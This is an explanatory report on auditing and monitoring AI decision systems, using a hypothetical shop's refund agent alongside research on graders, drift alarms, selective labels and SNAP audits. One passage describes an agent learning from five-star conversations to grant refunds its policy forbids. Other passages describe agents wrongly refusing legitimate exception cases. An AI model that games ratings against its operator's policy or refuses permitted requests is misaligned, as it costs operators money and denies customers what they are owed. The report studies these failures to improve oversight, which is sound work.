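Overall accuracy can also improve while accuracy on exception cases gets worse. If a new model halves the mistakes on ordinary requests, from 97 to about 49, but wrongly refuses 225 exception cases instead of 180, total mistakes fall from 277 to 274. A manager who compared the two models by overall accuracy would choose the new one.

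Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan. Test data usually don't separate them, so a model can score well on the label and still do badly on one kind. The researchers found differences in performance of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. They also tried three ways of finding such subsets: labelling the test cases more finely, searching the model's errors for patterns, and using software to group similar cases.

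Breaking the refund desk's accuracy down by product may not help. Suppose the shop sells ten kinds of product, and each has 1,000 requests a month, including 30 exception cases. If the desk makes mistakes at the same rates in every category, all ten have an accuracy of about 97.2%, so none stands out. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), which is also about medical imaging, points out that the failures that matter don't always match the information developers have. The shop's database records the product, but "left with a neighbour" appears only in the customer's message.

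### Uptime, error rates and scripted tests

Uptime and error rates are the right alarms for an order database that has gone down, but a low error rate is weak evidence that the system is making good decisions. The agents that Mazumder and Lia tested coped much better with timeouts and error messages than with stale or empty data, which produce no error. An error-rate alarm would therefore go off mainly for the faults that agents handle better.

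Many operators also run a fixed set of scripted test conversations. These reliably catch the return of a known fault, such as the use of a superseded policy, but cover little else. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, built a flight-booking agent with 20 policies and trained a small model to pose as a customer and find breaches. When ordinary code scored the conversations, a fixed set of scripts exposed breaches of 5% of the policies, while the trained testers exposed breaches of up to 55%. The testers had the advantage of practising on the same agent, but an operator could train its own testers the same way.

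A count of breaches can mislead in the same way as overall accuracy, because a few policies can account for most of the breaches and make a test look more thorough than it was. One untrained model acting as a customer produced 620 recorded breaches per 100 conversations, but three of the 20 policies accounted for 88% of them.

### When the score rises because the policy is broken

A resolution rate is the share of requests the system closes without help from staff. It measures how much work the system saves, but it counts the kettle refusal as a success and a correct referral as a failure. If the agent started referring all 300 exception cases to staff, as it probably should, the rate would fall by up to three percentage points, and a manager with a target might well reverse the change.

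According to a 2026 article from the trade publisher CX Foundation, too many brands put "customer containment" (keeping customers away from human staff) ahead of good support. The article attributes this partly to pressure to adopt AI quickly, citing research by the consultancy Gartner in which 91% of contact-centre leaders reported such pressure, up from 77% in 2025. The incentive to prioritise containment is easy to see, but the article is a commentator's opinion and doesn't establish how common the problem is.

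Average ratings measure whether customers are pleased. The customer who was paid twice for her lamp may well give five stars.

An agent can even learn from its ratings to break the policy. Suppose the shop saves the agent's highest-rated conversations and shows them to it as examples. A customer who missed the refund deadline talks the agent into a refund that the policy forbids, then gives it five stars. That conversation becomes an example, which makes the agent more likely to refund the next late customer, and those refunds produce more such examples.

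Suppose every customer leaves a rating. At first, the 2,000 customers refused refunds because they asked too late give an average of 2 stars and the other 8,000 give 4.5, so the overall average is 4.0. A few months later, the agent is granting half of the late requests, and those 1,000 customers give 5 stars each. The average rises to 4.3. Complaints fall, and conversations get shorter because fewer customers argue. At €40 a refund, the shop is paying out an extra €40,000 a month, most of it against its own policy. The choice of examples was enough to cause this, without any instruction to seek good reviews.

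The pre-execution check described earlier would have sent those refunds to a person. The danger remains where a desk has no such check or where code cannot test the rule.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people use it as a target. Participants in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues named it as a major challenge in monitoring, along with the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. The shop can protect itself by displaying the rating next to a number that should stay low, such as refunds paid more than 30 days after delivery. In this example, that number would have risen from almost zero to 1,000 a month.

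### Alarms on the incoming cases

Financial firms commonly watch for drift with the population stability index, or PSI. The software sorts cases into groups, such as kettles and everything else, and compares each group's current share of the cases, p, with its share in a reference period, q. It then adds up the result for all the groups:

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

The index is zero if no share has changed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) gives 0.2 as the usual threshold for a significant shift, but adds that it lacks a theoretical basis. The table applies the index to three changes at the refund desk, using the error rates from before the prompt edit.

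| Change | PSI | Does the alarm go off? | Extra wrong decisions a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promotion raises kettles from 10% to 30% of requests | 0.27 | Yes | None |
| Christmas presents raise exception cases from 3% to 15% | 0.21 | Only if the shop records which cases are exceptions | 708 |
| Of 100 customers who tell the neighbour story, 40 are honest instead of 90 | 0 | No | 50 |

The kettle promotion sets off a false alarm, because the desk handles kettles no worse than other products. The Christmas presents do real damage, but an alarm that monitors products, prices and dates might miss them.

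A better formula would not detect the lies about neighbours, because the alarm is calculated only from the incoming cases. If the right decisions change but the cases look the same (in the earlier notation for drift, P(Y|X) changes but P(X) does not), the alarm will go off just as often as it did by accident before the change. Watching the model's decisions as well doesn't help, because an unchanged model given the same kinds of case will keep making the same kinds of decision.

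In practice, a change in the right decision often leaves some trace. If word of the neighbour story spreads, more customers will probably tell it, and an alarm on the number of messages that mention a neighbour could catch that. Researchers have also proposed looking for indirect signs, such as two classifiers disagreeing more often. Solozobov objects that such methods work only if the change affects how the classifiers behave, and a fraudster who imitates honest customers closely enough can avoid that.

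### The blind period

To detect such a change reliably, the shop needs facts about individual decisions, and these often arrive late. The blind period is the time between a decision and the arrival of facts that show whether it was right. With card fraud, it usually lasts days or weeks, until the cardholder reports a charge. In medicine, it can last for years. The blind period for the lamp ends when the bank's notice arrives, but the one for the kettle may never end if the customer accepts the refusal.

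Solozobov tested how well automatic monitors work during a blind period, using a public dataset of 590,540 online card transactions that covered six months and of which 3.5% were fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple statistical model on the first 30 days of data to score transactions. Over the next five 30-day windows, monitors tracked 52 features of the transactions, the distribution of the model's scores, and the model's uncertainty. Solozobov altered the data in three ways to imitate drift.

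| Alteration | Windows in which the monitors detected it |
|---|---|
| Random noise added to three features | 5 of 5 |
| Noise added, and some fraud labels changed | 5 of 5 |
| A growing share of frauds relabelled as legitimate, with the features untouched | 0 of 5 |

The zero follows from the set-up, because the monitors received the same data with and without the relabelling. It illustrates the limit but isn't independent evidence for it. The gap is still striking. In the last window, the monitors' overall score was 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1 in both cases. The score calculated with the labels was 0.167 without the relabelling and 0.008 with it.

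The two perfect results probably overstate how well the monitors would detect failures in live use. Solozobov counted a detection when the monitors' score for an altered window differed by more than 0.05 from their score for the same window without the alteration. An operator of a live system has no unaltered copy to compare against. The added noise was also heavy, reaching twice a feature's normal spread by the last window.

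Solozobov also simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The score here combines how complete, recent, reliable and representative the evidence about the system is. With no drift, it fell to 0.51 after 30 days, 0.42 after 60 and 0.04 after 180. When the right decisions also changed, it fell to 0.24 after 60 days. Solozobov chose the formulas and weights behind these curves, and the fraud model was weak from the start, so they don't measure how quickly real evidence goes out of date. Still, the shop should display the age of its latest confirmed decisions next to its accuracy, so that nobody mistakes a figure from June for evidence about October.

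The experiment tested a fraud model that scores rows of data, not a language model that reads messages and applies a policy, so detection rates at a refund desk could be quite different. The limit on what the alarms can detect still applies to both kinds of model, because it depends only on whether the cases look the same.

### The model's own confidence

Some operators ask the model how sure it is and refer the doubtful cases to a person. Others use the average confidence as an estimate of accuracy. Both methods need the model to be well calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are right.

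Calibration can fail without any change in the model. Suppose the refund agent is 90% confident whenever it pays a customer who tells the neighbour story. That confidence is correct while 90 of every 100 such customers are honest. If the number drops to 40, the agent remains 90% confident, so the shop's estimate of its wrong grants doesn't change. Solozobov similarly argues that confidence-based estimates for fraud models usually become too optimistic just when the operator most needs them.

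Confidence can also be misplaced from the start. In the counting experiment by Dip and colleagues, the agents were fully confident in answers that were mostly wrong.

Low confidence is still a reasonable ground for referring a case. It is most useful when the input is visibly unfamiliar, such as a message in a language the agent reads badly. It helps much less in the kettle case, because a refusal that fits the rule's wording gives the model no obvious reason for low confidence.

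### Model graders

A model grader is a language model that scores another model's decisions. It can read all 10,000 cases in a month, including the customers' messages, so it could in principle detect the neighbour even without a database column for that detail. It is less certain that it would judge such cases correctly.

Researchers often report how well graders agree with people using Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

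κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Graders do well when the question is narrow and someone has written down what counts as a violation. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a grader and six people judged whether responses showed a particular violation. The grader agreed with the people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). Mazumder and Lia found that their grader agreed with two people about as well as the two agreed with each other (kappas between 0.69 and 0.87), but they kept ordinary code for the main pass-or-fail result. In *EADC* (2026), a benchmark on legal compliance, the grader's scores correlated with human scores at 0.82, though on only 36 responses. The benchmark's test questions came with reference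 answers and lists of what a response had to include or avoid, which a refund desk doesn't have for a new case.

Agreement is weaker on harder questions. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a grader with four legal experts on 50 appeal cases. Kappa on the one categorical judgement was 0.452, which the paper calls substantial but which is moderate on the scale researchers commonly use.

Long records can also make failures harder to detect. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three graders with human labels on 200 examples of coding agents' work, each labeled by three people. Agreement was strong on specific checks, such as which files the agent had read. The graders struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking every action through a long log. Judging policy compliance at a refund desk can also require the whole log, since a cancellation may be permitted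 only because of something the agent looked up ten steps earlier.

The two studies closest to policy-driven decisions found serious problems, in opposite directions. In *PROBE*, Mishra and colleagues compared a grader with people on 207 judgements about policy compliance. The people found violations in 20% of them and the grader in 77%. The grader missed only four of the violations people found but raised 121 false alarms, so about three in four of its flags were wrong. The people were the researchers themselves, so the comparison is less independent. The researchers later rescored all their results with ordinary code.

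In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) tested a committee of three models from different companies (Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3). The committee agreed with people on 24 of 30 agent runs (80%), but it caught only one of the five runs that contained violations. A grader that approved everything would have agreed with people on 25 runs. These figures imply a kappa of about 0.14, though the estimate is rough with only five violations. A grader can therefore have a fairly high agreement rate and still miss most of what the operator wants it to find.

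Graders may also share the errors of the model they grade. If the refund desk's grader receives the same policy text as the agent, it will probably approve the kettle refusal, since 34 days is over the limit. Using a grader from another company may not fix this. In the exceptions experiment by DiSorbo and colleagues, models from all four companies refused more often than people did in most of the situations, so one company's model might well approve another's rigid decision. Solozobov describes a similar weakness in comparing classifiers, since two that learned from the same biased data can both be wrong without disagreeing. Neither source measures how often a language-model grader repeats the mistakes of a refund agent.

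The shop can test its grader on cases with known reference decisions, such as the exception set described earlier. For both ordinary and exception cases, it should record how many wrong decisions the grader catches and how many right ones it flags. The grader will do better if the shop gives it the purpose of each rule and a narrow question, such as "Does the customer give a reason why the delivery date might not be the date she received the goods?" The shop should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the grading model, because otherwise a stricter grader could make it seem that the refund agent has got worse.

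### Coded monitors and the cost of false alarms

An automatic monitor doesn't need a grader for rules that code can express. Hua and colleagues used coded rules to check the records of agents' actions, as part of a scheme to compensate users for broken promises. The rules found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. Many of the missed violations depended on information that existed only in the conversation, such as whether the user had given permission. When the software recorded this information in separate data fields, detection rose to 79.8% and the false-positive rate to 7.4%. The refund desk could do the same by recording "courier confirmed later handover" as a field instead of leaving it in the agent's prose.

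Even a fairly low false-positive rate creates a lot of work when mistakes are rare. If a monitor at the refund desk had the first pair of rates, it would catch about 176 of the 277 wrong decisions but also flag about 651 of the 9,723 right ones. Reviewers would have to read 827 cases, which would take about 138 hours at ten minutes each, and only about one in five flags would be correct. These rates come from other tasks, and the rules would miss the kettle case anyway. But a manager can do the same calculation for any proposed alarm before buying it.

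### What practitioners lack, and what averages are good for

Rao and colleagues found no agreed way to do this kind of monitoring. Participants in their workshops, held in spring 2025, described a lack of trusted standards and tools. One said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". According to the literature they reviewed, the facts needed to score decisions after launch are often late, expensive or unavailable. Participants also wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or correction, and some did not know what their organisation would do when an alarm went off. How to combine automatic monitoring with human checks was still an open question. Practice may have improved since, but an operator should not assume that a monitoring product follows an established standard.

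Averages are still useful because they are easy to compute and catch sudden, broad failures quickly. The refund desk handles about 333 requests a day. Suppose it normally refuses a quarter of them, or 83. Chance moves that number by about eight on a typical day, so an alarm set at 107 refusals would rarely go off by accident, although weekends and sales would make it less precise. If a new courier's reversed dates turned 60 refunds a day into refusals, the count would jump to 143 and someone would investigate on the first day.

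The prompt edit that raised wrong refusals of exception cases from 60% to 90% increases the daily refusal count only from 83 to 86, which is too small a change to trigger the alarm.

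## How to audit outcomes

The prompt edit added 90 wrong refusals a month without triggering an alarm, so the shop can find them only by opening cases and deciding them again. An outcome audit does this for a planned sample, using reviewers' judgement or later facts to establish whether each decision was right.

The US government has required such audits for decades in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), which helps poor households buy food. State caseworkers make the decisions, but like a language model, they apply a long written policy to one case at a time. The federal regulation *§ 275.10 Scope and purpose* (eCFR) requires states to review one sample of households that receive benefits and another of households whose benefits they denied, suspended or ended. The SNAP rules address many questions that also arise at a refund desk, though the shop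 shouldn't copy all of the answers.

### List every decision, including the refusals

The shop should draw its audit from a complete list of the requests that arrived, because the decision log omits requests that never reached a decision. It should then match each request to its outcome. If 10,000 requests came in and the log shows 9,940 outcomes, somebody should find out what happened to the other 60.

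Under eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling*, states list each denial separately, so a household refused twice in a month appears twice. They leave out some groups, including applicants who withdrew before a decision and households under investigation for deliberate violations. The refund desk should keep withdrawn requests on its list, because an agent can talk a customer into giving up without recording a refusal.

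The regulators generally recommend systematic sampling, taking every kth case after a random start. To draw 150 cases from 2,100, the shop picks a random number from 1 to 14 and takes every 14th case from there. States may not replace a selected case with another, because awkward cases, such as those with half the record missing, may be the ones the system got wrong.

Xiao and Cai found a similar problem in one benchmark's scoring program. The program penalised wrong answers but left unanswered questions out of the total, so a model could score better by not answering than by answering wrongly. An audit that leaves out unfinished cases has the same flaw.

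### Divide the list into groups

The shop most needs to know about its exception cases, but no database field marks them. It has to use proxies, which are signs that a request might be an exception:

- The request is near a limit, for example between 25 and 45 days after delivery.
- The customer's message gives a reason, such as a neighbour, a hospital stay or a wrong address.
- Two models, or several runs of the same model, reach different decisions.

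The kettle request has the first two signs but may not have the third, since models from different companies can make the same rigid decision. The lamp might have none of them, so the shop would need another sign, such as a payment record that changed after the order.

Proxies miss cases, and this is hard to see in the results. Suppose the proxies pick out 150 of the 300 exception cases and nothing else. The other 150 stay in the ordinary group, and the desk wrongly refuses 60% of them. The group's error rate rises only from 1% to 1.9%, or 187 mistakes in 9,850 decisions. In a sample of 400, reviewers would expect to find seven or eight mistakes instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance. A low error rate among supposedly ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence that the proxies work.

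Dividing the remaining cases by decision helps, because the desk's mistakes on exception cases are nearly all refusals. Suppose, more realistically, that the signs flag 600 requests, of which 150 are exception cases. That leaves 2,100 refusals and 7,300 grants. The refusals include 90 missed exception cases that the desk wrongly refused, which raise the error rate among refusals to about 5%. The error rate among grants stays at about 1%. Reviewers who read the wrong refusals can see which signs the shop should add.

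### Choose how many cases to review

A sample gives only an estimate of the error rate, so the shop needs to know how far off it could be. For an error rate p and n reviewed cases, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A random sample of 200 from the month's 10,000 requests contains about six exception cases. With p = 0.6 and n = 6, the margin is 39 percentage points, so the true rate could be from about 21% to 99%. (The formula is unreliable for samples this small, but better formulas also give a very wide range.) If the shop instead draws 100 cases from the 300 exception cases, the margin falls to 10 points. If the shop only wants to know about this month, the margin is closer to 8 points, because the reviewers will have read a third of the month's exception cases.

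The formula can also be turned round to find the sample size for a chosen margin d:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a margin of 5 points, this gives 369 cases, more than the group contains. Correcting for the group's small size reduces the number to 166. If the shop can't estimate the error rate, it should use p = 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

When reviewers find no mistakes, the margin formula wrongly gives zero, so the rule of three is used instead. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no mistakes in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. After 300 cases without a mistake, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows for about 73 wrong grants in a group of 7,300.

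Rare faults are harder to find. Suppose a fault affects ten of the 10,000 requests, or 0.1%. A random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of leaving out any given request, so its chance of missing all ten is about 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. That leaves an 18% chance of seeing the fault even once. To raise that to 95%, the shop would have to review about 2,600 requests, which would take over 430 hours at ten minutes each. Even then, the reviewers might see only two or three affected cases and not notice what they have in common. If someone can imagine a fault in advance, looking for it with targeted test cases takes much less work.

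The margin of error depends mainly on how many cases the reviewers read. The total number of cases hardly matters unless it is small. SNAP's minimum sample sizes reflect this: a state with 10,000 participating households has to review 300 a year, and the minimum rises to 2,400 at 60,000 households and stays there for larger states. For denials and other negative decisions, the minimum levels off at 800 a year once a state makes 5,000 such decisions a month. States may use smaller samples, of 1,020 and 680 respectively, if they promise not to dispute the resulting error rates on the grounds that the sample was too small.

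### Have two people decide without seeing the system's answer

A reviewer who sees that the agent refused the kettle, with a real rule and a correct count of 34 days, will probably agree. The shop should give reviewers the customer's message, the records and the policy that applied on the relevant date, and have them write down their own decision before seeing the agent's. It should also hide later messages, because one like "I can't believe you refused" reveals the agent's decision, and mix the groups together so that reviewers can't tell which cases were refusals.

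An audit may need evidence from outside the records. SNAP reviewers interview selected households, ask for documents such as proof of income, and may contact other people to confirm what the household told them, according to *Who Are Quality Control Reviewers and Why Do They Review SNAP Cases?* by the Food and Nutrition Service of the US Department of Agriculture, which runs the programme. For the kettle, somebody has to ask the courier, because an audit that relies on the agent's file alone tests only whether the agent read it correctly.

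Reviewers should record their decision and the facts and rule that led to it, because a correct decision can rest on mistakes. Xiao and Cai describe a reference program that correctly calculated a taxpayer's exemptions as $4,000 even though it had counted the taxpayer's father twice and left out the taxpayer. Similarly, a refund agent might correctly refuse a refund for a clearance kettle because it misclassified the kettle as electronics. The same mistake will lead it to wrongly refuse a refund for a full-price kettle.

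If the two reviewers disagree, a third person should decide. In SNAP, federal staff check a smaller sample of each state's reviews, and a state that disputes a finding can take it to an arbitrator. Under eCFR's *§ 275.3 Federal monitoring*, the arbitrator must not have been directly involved in the federal check, looks only at the disputed points, and has 20 days to decide. The federal reviewers work from the state's own review records, so their check isn't blind and is less likely to catch a mistake that the state's reviewer argued for convincingly.

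Some disagreements will remain because the policy doesn't cover them, as with the download code. The shop should account for those cases, and any that reviewers could not complete, by reporting two error rates, one that counts them all as right and one that counts them all as wrong. If reviewers check 150 decisions, find 24 wrong and cannot settle another six, the two rates are 16% and 20%.

Reviewing 400 cases a month twice, at ten minutes per review, takes about 133 hours. Giving every case to one reviewer and a random fifth to a second takes 80 hours. This second design is close to the federal one for denials, in which a state that reviews 800 has about 160 of them checked again. The method described below uses the second reviews to correct the first.

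### Follow up later facts, including the ones nobody sees

Some mistakes appear only after the reviewers have finished. The bank's notice about the lamp may arrive three weeks later. The shop should keep every sampled case open for a fixed time, say 90 days, and then check for payment reversals, late courier records and the warehouse's inspection of returned goods. The period has to be the same for every month. Otherwise, June will look worse than September because its mistakes have had longer to appear.

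But the shop usually learns these facts only when it grants a refund, because the goods then come back and somebody inspects them. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, in which decision-makers see the true outcome only for cases decided one way. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the standard examples. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it grants bail, and an employer learns how well a candidate performs only if it hires them.

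In the notation used earlier for drift, the operator wants P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the case. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that the data instead show P(Y|X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that someone made the decision that reveals the outcome. These two probabilities can be very different.

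In a simulation in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023), an operator who looked only at the data the system had collected would have preferred the worse of two models. That model was a lending-style model trained on data that contained no successful applicants from one group, which made up 15% of the population. It refused everyone in the group, so it never received evidence that it was wrong, and repeated retraining didn't help. The other model started with representative data. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good applicant above a randomly chosen bad one. On the collected data, the first model had an AUC of 0.811 and the second 0.795. On an unbiased sample of the whole population, the first had 0.660 and the second 0.756.

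*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an even starker example, in which every applicant would repay. The model begins by favouring one kind of applicant, who make up 10% of the total, and refuses the other 90%. All the loans it makes are repaid, so retraining on them only strengthens the preference. A refund desk that fine-tunes its model on its own successful grants could reinforce an initial preference in the same way.

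Statisticians often correct a lopsided sample by weighting. If the desk grants one in 20 requests of some kind, each grant can stand in for 20 requests. But if the desk grants none, there are no grants to weight, a situation that De-Arteaga and colleagues argue is common under selective labels.

For policy-driven decisions, the best remedy is to review refusals as well as grants. This works better than it would for loans because the evidence often exists whatever the shop decided. The courier's record shows when the kettle reached the customer, but a lender has no record of whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. If the shop finds that 1% of its 7,500 grants were wrong but reviews none of its 2,500 refusals, its overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.75%, if every refusal was right, to 25.75%, if every refusal was wrong. Valdrighi and colleagues use bounds like these when they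 retrain a model. For refused applicants, they assume close to the worst outcome the bounds allow, which keeps the model within a limited distance of the one that full information would produce.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose another way to fill the gap. When experts consistently make the same decision on a type of case, the operator treats that decision as correct. They tested the idea on calls to a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. It made no difference to overall performance on the real data, probably because staff rarely dismissed a type of call that consistently. It helped on partly artificial data, which the researchers had built so that the consistent decisions were correct. The assumption is risky at a refund desk, because if every clerk had always applied the 30-day limit literally, the operator would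 treat the kettle refusal as correct.

Sometimes the only way to learn the outcome is to grant the request. Suppose the shop refuses 200 requests a month because the customer's photograph seems to show an opened box. It could accept a random 20 of them and inspect the goods when they come back. At €40 each, this would cost at most €800. If six of the 20 boxes were unopened, the shop would estimate that 30% of these refusals were wrong, with a 95% interval from 15% to 52%.

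How long to continue is less clear. Wei analysed a simple version of the problem, with identical applicants and an unknown but fixed success rate. A decision-maker that values early results more than later ones does best to stop accepting people once the evidence is bad enough, but one that cares only about the long-run average should always keep some chance of accepting. A shop whose customers change over time has another reason to continue, because last year's refusals are weak evidence about this year's boxes.

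Random grants are unsuitable where the law forbids them or where they could hurt the recipient. Chien and colleagues warn that people approved at random may end up with damaged credit, insecure jobs or unnecessary medical tests. In SNAP, households generally have to repay benefits they should not have received, so a random grant could leave a poor family in debt. A random refund on a kettle is harmless by comparison, but customers with the same facts are still treated differently, and the shop should be ready to explain why.

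### Weight the results and give an interval for each group

Suppose the shop reviews 400 cases from the three groups described above and finds 33 wrong decisions.

| Group | Decisions in the month | Reviewed | Wrong | Error rate | 95% interval | Estimated wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely exceptions | 600 | 150 | 24 | 16.0% | 11% to 23% | 96 |
| Other refusals | 2,100 | 150 | 8 | 5.3% | 2.7% to 10.2% | 112 |
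| Other grants | 7,300 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 73 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 33 | 2.8% | 1.2% to 4.5% | 281 |

Dividing 33 by 400 would give an error rate of 8.3%, about three times too high, because the shop deliberately reviewed more of the risky cases. Each group's error rate has to count in proportion to the group's size:

0.06 × 16.0% + 0.21 × 5.3% + 0.73 × 1.0% = 2.8%

The intervals for the groups use Wilson's formula, which still works when reviewers find few mistakes or none. In Python:

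```python
from math import sqrt

def interval(wrong, reviewed, z=1.96):
    p = wrong / reviewed
    k = z * z / reviewed
    centre = (p + k / 2) / (1 + k)
    half = z * sqrt(p * (1 - p) / reviewed + k / (4 * reviewed)) / (1 + k)
    return centre - half, centre + half

groups = {  # decisions, reviewed, wrong
    "likely exceptions": (600, 150, 24),
    "other refusals": (2100, 150, 8),
    "other grants": (7300, 100, 1),
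}

for name, (size, reviewed, wrong) in groups.items():
    low, high = interval(wrong, reviewed)
    print(name, round(size * wrong / reviewed), f"{low:.1%} to {high:.1%}")
```

The overall estimate is no more precise than one from a simple random sample of 400. Its main weakness is the large group of grants, where each mistake the reviewers find adds 73 wrong decisions to the monthly estimate. If they had found two wrong grants instead of one, the estimate would have been 354 wrong decisions instead of 281. A manager who mainly wants the overall rate should move some reviews from the likely exceptions to the grants.

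The grouped design locates the problem much better than a simple random sample would. The likely exceptions and other refusals make up 27% of the decisions but about three-quarters of the estimated mistakes. A simple random sample of 400 would have included only about 24 likely exceptions, with four mistakes among them.

The shop can narrow the intervals by combining several months of results, provided that the policy, the model and the group definitions have stayed the same. Adding a new sign to its proxies changes the groups, so the shop should calculate one month's results with and without that sign before comparing new results with earlier ones.

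### Correct many model grades with a few human reviews

Prediction-powered inference combines a model grader's judgements on all 10,000 cases with human reviews of a few hundred. It measures the grader's error on the reviewed cases and uses that error to correct the grader's result for the whole month.

SNAP combines its many state reviews with the smaller number of federal ones in a similar way. The states pay penalties for high error rates, so they have an obvious reason to find few mistakes. eCFR's *§ 275.23 Determination of State agency program performance* sets out a regression formula for combining the two sets of findings:

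y′ = y + b(X − x)

At the refund desk, y is the error rate that human reviewers find in their sample, x is the share of the same sample that the grader flags as wrong, and X is the share of all 10,000 cases that it flags. The result, y′, is the corrected error rate.

Suppose the grader flags 320 of the month's cases, so X is 3.2%. Reviewers find 14 wrong decisions in a random sample of 400, so y is 3.5%. The grader flags 16 of those 400, so x is 4.0%. The sample has a larger share of flagged cases than the month, which suggests that by chance it also has a larger share of wrong decisions. The formula therefore lowers the reviewers' figure.

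The number b determines by how much. For a grader that gives only yes or no, it is the error rate among flagged cases minus the error rate among the others. If 11 of the 16 flagged cases and three of the other 384 are really wrong, b is 0.69 − 0.01 = 0.68. The corrected rate is then:

3.5% + 0.68 × (3.2% − 4.0%) = 3.0%

The simplest form of prediction-powered inference sets b to 1. The estimate is then X + (y − x), the grader's rate for the whole month plus the average difference between reviewers and grader. Here it is 2.7%.

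The shop's gain depends on the grader. The margins below assume that reviewers check 400 randomly chosen cases and that the true error rate is 2.8%.

| Grader | Margin with b estimated | Margin with b = 1 | Human reviews that would give the estimated-b margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ±1.6 points | | 400 |
| Catches 80% of wrong decisions, flags 1% of right ones | ±1.1 points | ±1.2 points | About 880 |
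| Catches 64% of wrong decisions, flags 7% of right ones | ±1.5 points | ±2.6 points | About 450 |

The last row uses roughly the rates of the coded monitor from the previous section. A grader that weak adds very little, and with b fixed at 1, its false alarms make the estimate worse than it would be without the grader, so the shop should estimate b from the reviewed cases.

The method is valid only if the reviewed cases are a random sample of the graded ones. If the cases are divided into groups, the shop has to apply the method within each group and then weight the results as before. It also has to use the same version of the grader throughout, and it should not adjust the grader using the cases it uses to measure the grader's errors. The correction moves the grader's result towards the reviewers' judgement, so if the reviewers also accept the kettle refusal, the corrected figure will be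 wrong too.

### What the food-assistance audit has found

States paid 10.62% of SNAP benefits incorrectly in the fiscal year to September 2025, counting both overpayments and underpayments (USDA, 2026). These errors totaled $10.1 billion. Overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points of the rate and underpayments 1.33 (Bergh and Rosenbaum, *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, 2026). The rate was 10.93% the year before (USDA Food and Nutrition Service, *USDA Releases Annual SNAP Payment Error Rates for FY 2024*, 2025). The rate excludes small errors, using a threshold of $57 in fiscal 2025 and $58 in fiscal 2026 (USDA Food and Nutrition Service, *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026*, 2025).

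The audit of denials, suspensions and terminations gives a much higher figure. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) reports a national error rate of 43.81% for these decisions in fiscal 2024, with state rates ranging from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia.

The 44% rate includes procedural faults, such as a late notice or one without the required wording, as USDA Food and Nutrition Service explains. A correct refusal with a defective letter counts as an error, so the rate is not the share of refusals that were wrong. The two national rates also measure different things, since the payment rate is a share of money and the other is a share of decisions. A refund desk should report wrong refusals and badly explained refusals separately, because no one can tell from a combined figure how many customers should have received refunds.

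CLASP (2023), an anti-poverty group, similarly criticizes the government for not calculating how much wrongly refused households should have received, so their losses never appear in dollars beside the overpayments. The refund desk can easily calculate such losses. At €40 each, its 180 wrong refusals of exception cases cost customers €7,200 a month.

The larger problem is that a 2025 law gives states a reason to reduce payment errors even if that means refusing eligible households. States with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to cover between 5% and 15% of their benefit costs, in most cases from October 2027. Refusing an eligible household does not raise that rate, and Bergh and Rosenbaum, who work for a think tank that opposes the law, point out that wrong refusals carry no comparable penalty. Utah's payment error rate in fiscal 2025 was 5.54%, low enough to avoid the charge,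 but its error rate for denials and terminations the year before was 67.15%. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that some states have tried to reduce payment errors partly by making it harder for eligible families to get benefits. A refund manager judged only on wrong grants could likewise reduce them by refusing every doubtful request.

The SNAP audit is also slow. The government publishes each fiscal year's rates the following June, so a mistake made in October 2024 was first included in a public figure 20 months later. That delay may be tolerable for calculating penalties, but a refund desk with a faulty prompt needs results within weeks.

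Public accounts of the live language-model systems described earlier give no comparable figures, so an organisation that buys such a system has little to compare its own error rate with. The buyer should ask the supplier how many refusals it has reviewed and who decided whether they were right.

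## What user feedback, complaints and appeals catch

An audit takes weeks and covers a few hundred decisions, but every customer reads their own decision the day it arrives, and some write in when it looks wrong. Twice in recent years, Anthropic learned of faults that had made its products worse because users complained.

### Two episodes in which users noticed first

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) explains how three server faults degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes the company made in March and April 2026 to its coding agent, Claude Code, and two related products.

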